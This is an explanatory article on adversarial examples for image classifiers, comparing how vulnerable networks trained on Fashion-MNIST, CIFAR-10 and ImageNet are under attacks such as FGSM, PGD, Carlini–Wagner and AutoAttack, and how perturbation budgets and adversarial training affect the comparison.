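# Adversarial examples on Fashion-MNIST and on natural photographs: does dataset complexity change vulnerability?

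## The datasets, the attacks and how vulnerability is measured

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Networks of many different designs share this weakness, but the published figures for how vulnerable they are differ between datasets, and much of the early work used small grey images that look nothing like photographs.

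### The four datasets

The online fashion retailer Zalando released Fashion-MNIST in 2017 as a replacement for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which researchers had tested new methods for years. MNIST had become too easy, with the best systems classifying more than 99.7% of its test digits correctly. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) kept MNIST's size and format but replaced the digits with clothes, shoes and bags. The set has 70,000 grey images of 28×28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten equal classes: T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. A support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) that scored 97.3% on MNIST scored 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Researchers still use the set when they want something harder than digits at the same image size, as in *Machine learning development for quantum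 computing and neutrino physics* (2026).

Zalando's researchers made the Fashion-MNIST images from the shop's own product photographs, which professionals had taken from the front against a light grey background. They left out white products, which had too little contrast. They then trimmed the edges, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, sharpened the outlines, centred the item, inverted the brightness and discarded the colour. Each finished image shows a single bright object in the middle of a nearly black square.

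CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten equal classes, among them airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. The objects appear in the surroundings where they were photographed. ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, according to Pan and Zufelt's *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Many ImageNet classifiers take a standard crop of 224×224 pixels.

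A network receives each of these images as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green, blue) for a colour one. The length of the list, called the input dimension, is 28 × 28 = 784 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 for the ImageNet crop, which is 192 times the Fashion-MNIST figure.

### What "complexity" can mean

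"Complexity" covers several quantities that do not necessarily increase together, even though natural photographs seem obviously more complex than Fashion-MNIST's catalogue pictures of clothing. Input dimension, the crudest of these quantities, depends only on image size and the number of colour channels, so it would be the same for a set of 28×28 greyscale images of pure noise as for Fashion-MNIST.

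Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images of a dataset vary locally. For example, photographs of one sneaker on a turntable under a dimmable lamp have an intrinsic dimension of two. Each photograph is a list of 784 numbers, but the sneaker's angle and the lamp's brightness determine all of them. For real datasets, researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension from the images. The dimension gap is the input dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, or 782 for the sneaker photographs. It is roughly the number of directions in pixel space in which the images never vary.

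The spread of a class, or how much of pixel space its images cover, is different from its intrinsic dimension. A family of images with intrinsic dimension one might be a short straight segment in a corner of the space, or a very long curve that passes close to almost every possible image. Theorists call a class localised when it occupies a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension grows.

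The input dimension and the dimension gap can both grow without the pictures looking any more complex. If each pixel in Fashion-MNIST is replaced with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the pictures become 56×56 and the input dimension rises from 784 to 3,136. The intrinsic dimension stays the same, so the dimension gap grows by 2,352. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in pixel count, colour, background, pose and the variety of objects within a class, so a raw difference in robustness between them can't be attributed to any one of these factors. Comparing Fashion-MNIST with MNIST helps a little, because the two have the same input dimension but different content.

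### The size of a change

An attack changes the original image x by δ, a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value. The ℓ∞ size of δ is its largest entry, ignoring signs. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The mean squared error, or MSE, is the squared ℓ2 size divided by n. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) also lists ℓ0, the number of pixels changed.

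An experimenter picks one of these measures and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, the changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it to any other class, the size of δ is at most ε, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

### Three kinds of attack

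The attacks below are "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the network and all its weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Training minimizes the loss, L(x, y), which is high when the network gives the true label y of image x a low probability. The gradient, ∇L(x, y), gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

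Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear around x, no change of ℓ∞ size ε could raise it further. A real network's loss is not linear, so the best direction at x may be a poor one once the image has moved. The method was designed for speed, and Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it was never meant to find the smallest change that works.

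Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

where α is the step size and P, the projection, brings the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step has carried it too far. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is trivial: cut off each pixel value at x − ε and x + ε, and at 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds ε. Against CIFAR-10 networks Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

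FGSM and PGD both take the budget as given and look for an error inside it. Minimum-distortion attacks start from the opposite end and look for the smallest change that produces an error at all. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a case that has an exact answer. Let a classifier choose between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. Its decision boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way across is the perpendicular:

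r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. If the score is 2 and the weight vector has length 4, the boundary lies 0.5 away. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network by its flat approximation at the current image, takes the perpendicular step, makes a new approximation there, and goes on until the label changes. A final stretch of 2% carries the image clear of the boundary. With more than two classes, each round works out the distance to the boundary with every rival class and heads for the nearest. A version for ℓ∞ replaces the perpendicular step by one that moves all pixel values equally.

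Because the procedure is greedy, its answer is an upper limit on the true smallest change. Later attacks tightened it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, in the form that Yuan and colleagues give, minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

where g measures how far a chosen wrong class trails the leading one and drops to zero once that class leads. A small c favours small changes, which may fail, and a large c favours success at the price of bigger changes, so the attacker searches for the c that works best. FAB, a more recent descendant of DeepFool, again uses flat approximations of the boundary between the true class and a wrong one.

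### Scores, and training against attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker has had a go at every one of them within the budget. At a budget of zero it equals ordinary, "clean" accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. The two are linked:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

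Some papers, such as *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attacks, divide by all test images instead, so images that the network already got wrong count as successes. The difference is large when clean accuracy is low. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a robust accuracy of 27.6% for an ImageNet network. Its attack success rate is 56% by the definition above and 72% if all test images are counted. ImageNet classifiers tend to have lower clean accuracy than classifiers of clothing, so mixing the definitions would create an artificial gap between the datasets.

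A minimum-distortion attack measures the distance from each image to an error. The share of images whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so a single attack gives the robust accuracy for every ε. Authors often report the median distance, which is the ε at which the attack succeeds on half the images.

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

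max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all δ within the budget.

The inner maximum is an attack, in practice a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had done the same with their one-step method. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test images were attacked with the same method as the training images. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, a network trained on one-step attacks learns to handle those attacks but has no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples did protect against other attacks, but it reduced accuracy on clean images. Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

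### Why weak attacks flatter a network

A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. Reported robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under one particular attack, and adding a second attack can lower this figure but never raise it. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network just mentioned scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Measured minimum distances also depend on the attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM needed changes about five times as large as DeepFool's, so using FGSM alone would have made the network seem about five times as robust.

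The problem is more severe when the gradient disappears than when the attack takes too few steps. When a network is extremely confident, the usual loss (cross-entropy) becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. This confidence doesn't affect robustness, since multiplying all of a network's output scores by a thousand increases it without changing any label. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.7% under an improved PGD with the usual loss, but 41.2% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

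Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that the experimenter does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the scale-free loss. The third is FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 networks from published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in every case but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence went from 64% to zero. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses it as the standard measurement, and had more than 120 entries by the time of *Reliable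 Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The choice of software can also matter. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different versions of the same attack gave markedly different results.

In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack alone brought robust accuracy below the originally reported figure for all nine MNIST networks, but for only eight of the other 40 networks, nearly all of which classified photographs. It was stronger than PGD with the usual loss on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network (88.6% robust accuracy against 90.6%), but much weaker on their CIFAR-10 network (53.1% against 44.8%). A study that uses only PGD may therefore overestimate robustness more for small grey images than for photographs. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that Fashion-MNIST behaves like MNIST in this respect.

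### What "equally small" means

Even with perfect attacks, a comparison between datasets needs a budget that is in some sense the same for both. Suppose an attacker changes each of an image's n pixel values by exactly ε. The squared changes add up to nε², so the ℓ2 size is ε√n and the MSE is nε²/n = ε². The middle columns below give these values for the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The last column gives the change per pixel value when the ℓ2 size is fixed at 0.5 and the change is spread evenly over the image.

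| Images | Pixel values (n) | ℓ2 size of a change of 8/255 everywhere | MSE of that change | Change per pixel value when ℓ2 size is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 0.00098 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.00098 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 crop | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.00098 | 0.33/255 |

At the same ℓ∞ budget and the same MSE, the ℓ2 change can be about 14 times as large on an ImageNet photograph as on a Fashion-MNIST image. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each pixel value by a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit file can store. Clothing images could therefore be more robust than photographs at equal ℓ∞ size but less robust at equal ℓ2 size, without either measurement being wrong.

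The figures in the ℓ2 column are upper bounds. Actual perturbations on Fashion-MNIST are noticeably smaller because most of the background is black or close to it. A pixel value of 0 can't be lowered, so the attack can't change a black pixel where the gradient is negative.

The ℓ2 size of a perturbation depends on the size of the image, as the enlarged clothing pictures from earlier show. Enlarging a perturbed sneaker to 56×56 by repeating pixels doubles the perturbation's ℓ2 size, although the perturbation looks the same and its ℓ∞ size and MSE do not change. This is a reason to prefer a measure of change per pixel value, such as MSE, when image sizes differ. But MSE can hide large, local changes by averaging them over the whole image. Turning one value from 0 to 1 gives an MSE of 0.0013 on a Fashion-MNIST picture, which is more than changing every value by 8/255 gives. On the ImageNet crop,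 the same one-value change gives less than a hundredth of the MSE of the 8/255 change.

Researchers have settled on a different budget for each dataset. Croce and Hein used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and mostly 4/255 for ImageNet, and ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. The ImageNet ℓ2 budget is slightly stricter per pixel value than the CIFAR-10 one, despite being six times as large, because the images are bigger (a root-mean-square change of 0.0077 on a 224×224 crop, against 0.0090). The MNIST ℓ∞ budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one. The usual justification, which goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that a digit is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read it after the change. This justification is weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where shades of grey carry the texture of a pullover.

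Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the ℓ2 size of the change by the ℓ2 size of the image. Both sizes grow with the square root of the pixel count, other things being equal, so the pixel count largely cancels. But the ratio depends on brightness, because a mostly black picture has a small ℓ2 size. The same change therefore gives a larger ratio on that picture than on a bright photograph with the same number of pixels.

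## How easily attacks succeed on clothing images and on photographs

Strong attacks fool an undefended network on almost every image, whether it is a clothing image or a natural photograph. The datasets differ in how large a change the attacker needs. In the most direct comparison of Fashion-MNIST with CIFAR-10, the smallest successful changes were nearly four times as large in ℓ2 norm on the clothing images, and about seven times as large per pixel value. Results from studies that rely on the one-step FGSM are much less consistent, and the networks and perturbation budgets used make them hard to interpret.

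### One-step attacks on several datasets

Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a separate convolutional network (the standard design for images, which slides small filters across the picture) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. He attacked each network with FGSM, retrained it on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and attacked it again. The fourth column below shows the accuracy lost in the first attack divided by the clean accuracy. This equals the attack success rate if the attack corrected none of the network's existing mistakes.

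| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Share of correct answers lost | Accuracy under FGSM after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.2% | 65.9% | 24% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.3% | 60.5% | 31% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 37% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet | 74.3% | 46.7% | 37% | 70.0% |

The photographs look slightly more vulnerable than the clothing images. Chowdhury compares the raw drops in accuracy, and by that measure Fashion-MNIST (26.8 points) and ImageNet (27.6 points) are nearly equal, because the ImageNet network was less accurate before the attack.

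Even the six-point gap in the fourth column is hard to interpret, because the paper gives two different budgets for it. One table lists ε as 0.1 for all four datasets, while another lists the same accuracies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ε at 0.03. If the second is right, the photographs lost more accuracy than the clothing did even though their pixels were changed less than a third as much, and the real gap in vulnerability is much wider than six points suggests. Chowdhury also standardised the colour images before training by shifting and rescaling their pixel values, so the same ε allows a different amount of change than it would on values between 0 and 1. The networks were also weak, since the 86.2% accuracy on MNIST is eleven points below that of the support vector machine Xiao and colleagues tried on the same digits in 2017.

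In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Podder and Ghosh report results for six attacks on MNIST: FGSM, an iterated version of it, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and one that changes as few pixels as possible. They report only FGSM for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. With a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell to 19% on Fashion-MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100. Guessing would give 10% on the first two, so a budget this large leaves little room for a difference between them to appear.

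Podder and Ghosh then lowered the budget to 0.01 and changed some of the training settings. Under attack, the Fashion-MNIST network was 59.7% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network was 18.7% accurate. This 41-point gap is far larger than Chowdhury's, but Podder and Ghosh list these figures without the same networks' clean accuracy, so some of the gap may have existed before the attack. The architectures also differed, with one hidden layer of 128 units for Fashion-MNIST and three convolutional layers for CIFAR-10.

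Some of the paper's other measurements cannot be right as reported. It gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the attacked images, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 equals −10 · log₁₀(MSE). An FGSM attack of size 0.1 changes each pixel by at most 0.1, so the MSE is at most 0.01 and the ratio must be at least 20. The paper reports 4.28 for Fashion-MNIST, which corresponds to an MSE of 0.37. Carlini and Wagner's attack, among the strongest of the six, left the MNIST network with 97.7% accuracy, which suggests that the attack was badly configured. The direction of the gap agrees with better-controlled studies, but its size deserves little weight.

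### The smallest change that works

*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) has the best side-by-side figures. It compares a new defensive training method with older ones, using the same set of attacks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The normally trained networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 92.0% on clothing and 92.3% on photographs, so unequal clean accuracy does not distort the comparison. PGD with 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 0.3% on Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, and to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 (0.031).

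FGSM with the same budgets left 16.6% and 16.0%. A reader who saw only those two numbers would conclude that clothing and photographs are equally vulnerable, although the attacker was allowed three times as much change on the clothing. (Chowdhury's undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 49% under the same attack with a budget at least about as large, another sign that his budget was effectively smaller than stated.)

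The more informative test doesn't limit how much the attack can change an image. In this test, Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distortion attack succeeded on 100% of the images in both datasets. That rate means little by itself, since an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a sneaker with one of a sandal. The average length of the changes was 0.406 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.108 on CIFAR-10.

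For comparison, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, gives average smallest changes for a different set of CIFAR-10 networks. For ImageNet, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, attacked two ready-made networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, on 20,480 photographs. They computed the gradient once per image, moved the image along it, and tried 256 lengths up to an ℓ2 size of 5. At least one length caused an error for 94.2% of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and for 97.1% with VGG-19. The smallest change for nearly all of these photographs is therefore at most 5, and probably much smaller, because a search along a single line misses most of the changes that would cause an error.

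The table gives the MSE in millionths, calculated from the average ℓ2 size. The last column gives the square root of the MSE in 8-bit pixel levels.

| Images | Training | Attack | ℓ2 size | MSE (millionths) | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | Carlini–Wagner | 0.406 | 210 | 3.7/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | Carlini–Wagner | 0.108 | 3.8 | 0.5/255 |
| CIFAR-10, another network | ordinary | FAB | 0.21 | 14 | 1.0/255 |
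| ImageNet | ordinary | one gradient direction | at most 5 for 94% of images | at most 166 | at most 3.3/255 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | Carlini–Wagner | 2.142 | 5,850 | 19.5/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | Carlini–Wagner | 0.697 | 158 | 3.2/255 |
| CIFAR-10, other networks | adversarial | FAB | 0.70–0.73 | 160–173 | 3.2–3.4/255 |

For networks with ordinary training, the Fashion-MNIST change is 3.8 times as long as the CIFAR-10 change, and its MSE is 55 times as large. The MSE ratio is larger because MSE uses the squared length, which turns 3.8 into about 14, and because the Fashion-MNIST change is spread over about a quarter as many pixel values, which multiplies the ratio by another 3.9. The last column shows that the average change, if spread evenly, would be half of the smallest step an 8-bit file can store on CIFAR-10 and nearly four steps on Fashion-MNIST.

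ImageNet's upper limit in MSE is below the Fashion-MNIST average, so ImageNet photographs need less change per pixel value than clothing images, even with a crude attack. The upper limit of 5 in ℓ2 size does not establish where ImageNet ranks by that measure.

The two CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training differ by a factor of two in the size of the change needed to fool them. The choice of attack does not explain this, because the network that needed 0.21 under FAB also needed 0.21 under Carlini and Wagner's attack. If that network is the fairer comparison, the clothing changes are still larger than the photograph changes, but only 1.9 times as long and 3.8 times as large per pixel value, about half the ratios for the other network.

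All these figures except the ImageNet limit are means, which a few hard-to-attack images can raise. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes this kind of comparison using the median squared ℓ2 distance, which is less sensitive to outliers, but it covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, not Fashion-MNIST. The MSE column is also slightly too low wherever it is calculated from means, because the square of a mean length is less than the mean of the squared lengths.

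### Clothing and photographs with the same network design

The comparison above pairs a small network for clothing with a much deeper one for photographs. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) avoids this problem by using the same network design for Fashion-MNIST and for SVHN, a set of 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers. PGD raised the error rate from 9.4% to 81.9% on clothing with a budget of 0.1, and from 16.0% to 83.4% on house numbers with a budget of 0.01. With attack success rates of 80.0% and 80.3%, the attack succeeded about as often on the photographs with a tenth of the budget, or a fifth in ℓ2 terms.

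Using the one-step attack would again have led to a different conclusion. FGSM succeeded on 76% of the correctly classified clothing images, nearly as many as PGD, but on only 55% of the house numbers. At least in this experiment, the weaker attack overstated the photograph network's robustness much more than the clothing network's. If the same is true elsewhere, comparisons like Chowdhury's understate the gap.

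Traffic signs, like house numbers, are a narrow kind of photograph. Sutton and colleagues used the same network design for Fashion-MNIST and for six classes of German traffic signs, photographed in colour at 30×30 pixels. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes, such as pullover and dress. They chose signs that look clearly different from one another, which should make attacks harder. Median accuracy on test images was 99.4% for clothing and 98.5% for signs. Their attack succeeded on 53% of the clothing images and 77% of the signs. On CIFAR-10, for which they added two layers to the network, it succeeded on 90% of the images.

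Most of the 47% of clothing images that survived this attack could probably be fooled by a different one. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every clothing image in the 2020 tests with an average ℓ2 change of 0.406, while Sutton and colleagues searched up to 5. Their networks chose between two classes instead of ten, which puts errors further away, but is unlikely to put them twelve times further. More likely, most of the images survived because the attack moves in a straight line along the gradient at the original image, and misses the decision boundary if it lies in another direction. Vanishing gradients may also have protected some images, because the networks ended in a function that flattens out when the network is confident. The experiment therefore measures both how near the errors are and how well a single gradient points towards them.

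In the same study, vulnerability varied within CIFAR-10, so a single figure for the dataset can mislead. Across its 45 pairs of classes, the attack success rate ranged from 70% for frogs against ships to 99.8% for cats against dogs. The image size, network design and attack were the same for every pair, but the successful changes had an average ℓ2 size of 1.42 for frogs and ships and only about a quarter of that, 0.35, for the more similar-looking cats and dogs.

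Random noise reverses the order of the datasets, making the clothing networks appear the most vulnerable. For each image on which the attack had succeeded, Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the successful one. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error for 57% of the clothing images, 41% of the CIFAR-10 images, and 2.5% or less of the ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet networks therefore tolerate much larger changes in almost all directions, even though very small changes in the right direction cause errors.

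### The customary budgets

The table lists the usual ℓ∞ budget for each dataset, including 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, and the largest ℓ2 size and MSE that each budget permits.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | In steps of 1/255 | Largest ℓ2 size | Largest MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.00098 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.00025 |

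The limit on how much an attack can change each pixel value is 3.2 times as large on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 times as large as on ImageNet. Measured by the ℓ2 size of the whole change, however, ImageNet has the largest limit of the three.

For networks without a defence, accuracy at the customary budgets hides a fourfold difference between the two datasets in the distance an attack needs. The CIFAR-10 budget permits an ℓ2 change of up to 16 times the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed there, and the Fashion-MNIST budget permits up to seven times the average needed on clothing. Both budgets are so far above what an undefended network can withstand that accuracy falls to about zero on either dataset.

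For networks that resist attacks, the unequal budgets make the gap look smaller than it is. Reducing ε cannot lower a network's robust accuracy, because the larger budget already allows every change that the smaller one does. A Fashion-MNIST network with a robust accuracy of 79% at 0.1 would have at least 79% at 8/255, and a CIFAR-10 network with 47% at 8/255 would have at most 47% at 0.1. With both networks at either budget, the gap would be at least 32 points.

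### Networks trained to resist attacks

Those two numbers come from *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, which includes networks trained on PGD examples using the method of Mądry and colleagues. The table lists them with earlier and later results. Each result was measured at the usual budget for its dataset, though the budget for the ImageNet row is less certain. Croce and Hein, who tested that network, mostly used 4/255 for ImageNet.

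| Dataset | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2017 | 78.3% | 68.4% | PGD |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2020 | 87.5% | 79.1% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | not given | 59.5% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 82.7% | 47.0% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | not given | 71.1% | AutoAttack |
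| ImageNet | 2020 | 63.4% | 27.6% | AutoAttack |

The two rows from the 2020 defence paper, with PGD at 1,000 steps, give the fairest comparison because the same team trained and attacked both networks. Among images the networks had classified correctly, the attack caused errors on 10% of the clothing images and 43% of the photographs. Starting PGD from many random points hardly changed these results. On a sample of 1,000 test images, the worst-case accuracy over 1,000 starts was 79.6% for Fashion-MNIST and 44.9% for CIFAR-10.

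Adversarial training lengthened the smallest successful change by a similar factor on both datasets, about five on clothing and six and a half on photographs. The smallest successful change was still 3.1 times as long on clothing as on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 times before. Part of the remaining difference may come from the training itself. If the researchers trained and tested each network with the same budget, as is usual, the clothing network was trained on changes three times as large per pixel value.

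The 2017 Fashion-MNIST accuracy, from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, is lower but more reliable. The paper's training method computes an upper limit on the loss that any change within the budget could cause, and minimises that limit. This limit guarantees that no attack within 0.1 can raise the network's error rate on the test images above 34.5%. Its robust accuracy is therefore at least 65.5%, so the 68.4% measured with PGD is at most 2.9 percentage points too high. On house numbers, with a budget of only 0.01, the same method guaranteed an accuracy of about 59%.

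Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017. RobustBench lists a 2019 model with 59.5% under AutoAttack, a harder test. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of results from the leaderboard, includes a 2021 model at 66.1% and two 2023 models at 70.7% and 71.1%. Such a list can lag behind the leaderboard, so the current record may be higher than 71.1%.

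The small gap between 79.1% for clothing and 71.1% for photographs is misleading, because the budgets are unequal and the networks differ greatly in size. The three CIFAR-10 models on that list are all WideResNets with 70 layers, while the clothing network from 2020 has six. RobustBench ranks defences for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so researchers have a reason to compete on photographs and much less reason to spend large amounts of computing on Fashion-MNIST. The 79.1% does not establish the limit of what is possible on clothing, since it comes from an ordinary adversarially trained network that served as a baseline for another method.

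The ImageNet figure is also several years old and shouldn't be taken as the current state of the art. The best ImageNet defences now use transformers rather than the WideResNets that lead on CIFAR-10. The choice of attack also affects the results considerably. In 2020, the bit-plane paper reported 43.4% accuracy on ImageNet for an adversarially trained network under twenty steps of PGD, far above the 27.6% in the table. But that attack was targeted, so it succeeded only if the network gave one particular wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the paper's own defence scored 63.1% when the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen class and 34.4% when any error would do. The 43.4% probably overstates robustness to untargeted attacks by a roughly similar margin.

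### Other differences between the networks

Network size affects these comparisons even without any defence. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, trained 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly ten thousand to a million adjustable weights, on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. He trained each network five times and attacked it with FGSM and twenty steps of PGD. Networks with more weights were generally more accurate under attack, until the advantage levelled off. Dividing each result by the network's clean accuracy weakened the trend but did not remove it.

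Researchers usually use a larger network for photographs, because a small one classifies them badly. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), for example, counts only correctly classified images, which removes the effect of unequal clean accuracy, but it still uses a five-layer network for Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Borji's evidence suggests that the larger network should make the photographs less vulnerable, if it has any effect, so it can't easily explain why they turn out to be more vulnerable. However, his networks were all small, and ResNet-18 differs from them in much more than its number of weights.

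The training recipe has a larger effect. Mixup, one of the methods in the 2020 tests, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. It is not a defence in the usual sense, and PGD at the standard budgets still reduced accuracy to zero on both datasets. However, Mixup changed the average distance to the nearest error, measured with Carlini and Wagner's attack, on only one of the datasets.

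| Training | ℓ2 size, Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2 size, CIFAR-10 | Ratio of ℓ2 sizes | Ratio per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.406 | 0.108 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Mixup | 0.186 | 0.104 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, one-step (FGSM) | 0.715 | 0.078 | 9.2 | 18 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.142 | 0.697 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

With Mixup, the clothing network tolerated less than half as much change as before, while the CIFAR-10 network's tolerance barely changed. One-step adversarial training helped the clothing network but made the CIFAR-10 network slightly worse than no defence, so it had the opposite effect on the gap between them. That CIFAR-10 network was 96.9% accurate under FGSM, higher than on clean images, but 0.0% accurate under 1,000 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues had already reported this weakness of one-step training. Chowdhury used FGSM both to retrain his networks and to test them, so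 they could have the same fault, and the recovery to 71% on CIFAR-10 in his table is not evidence against it.

In every row of this table, the clothing images need a larger change than the photographs by both measures. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the ℓ2 ratio ranges from 1.8 to 9.2 for the same attack on the same two sets of images. The 3.8 in the first row would therefore give little support to an explanation that predicted a ratio of exactly four.

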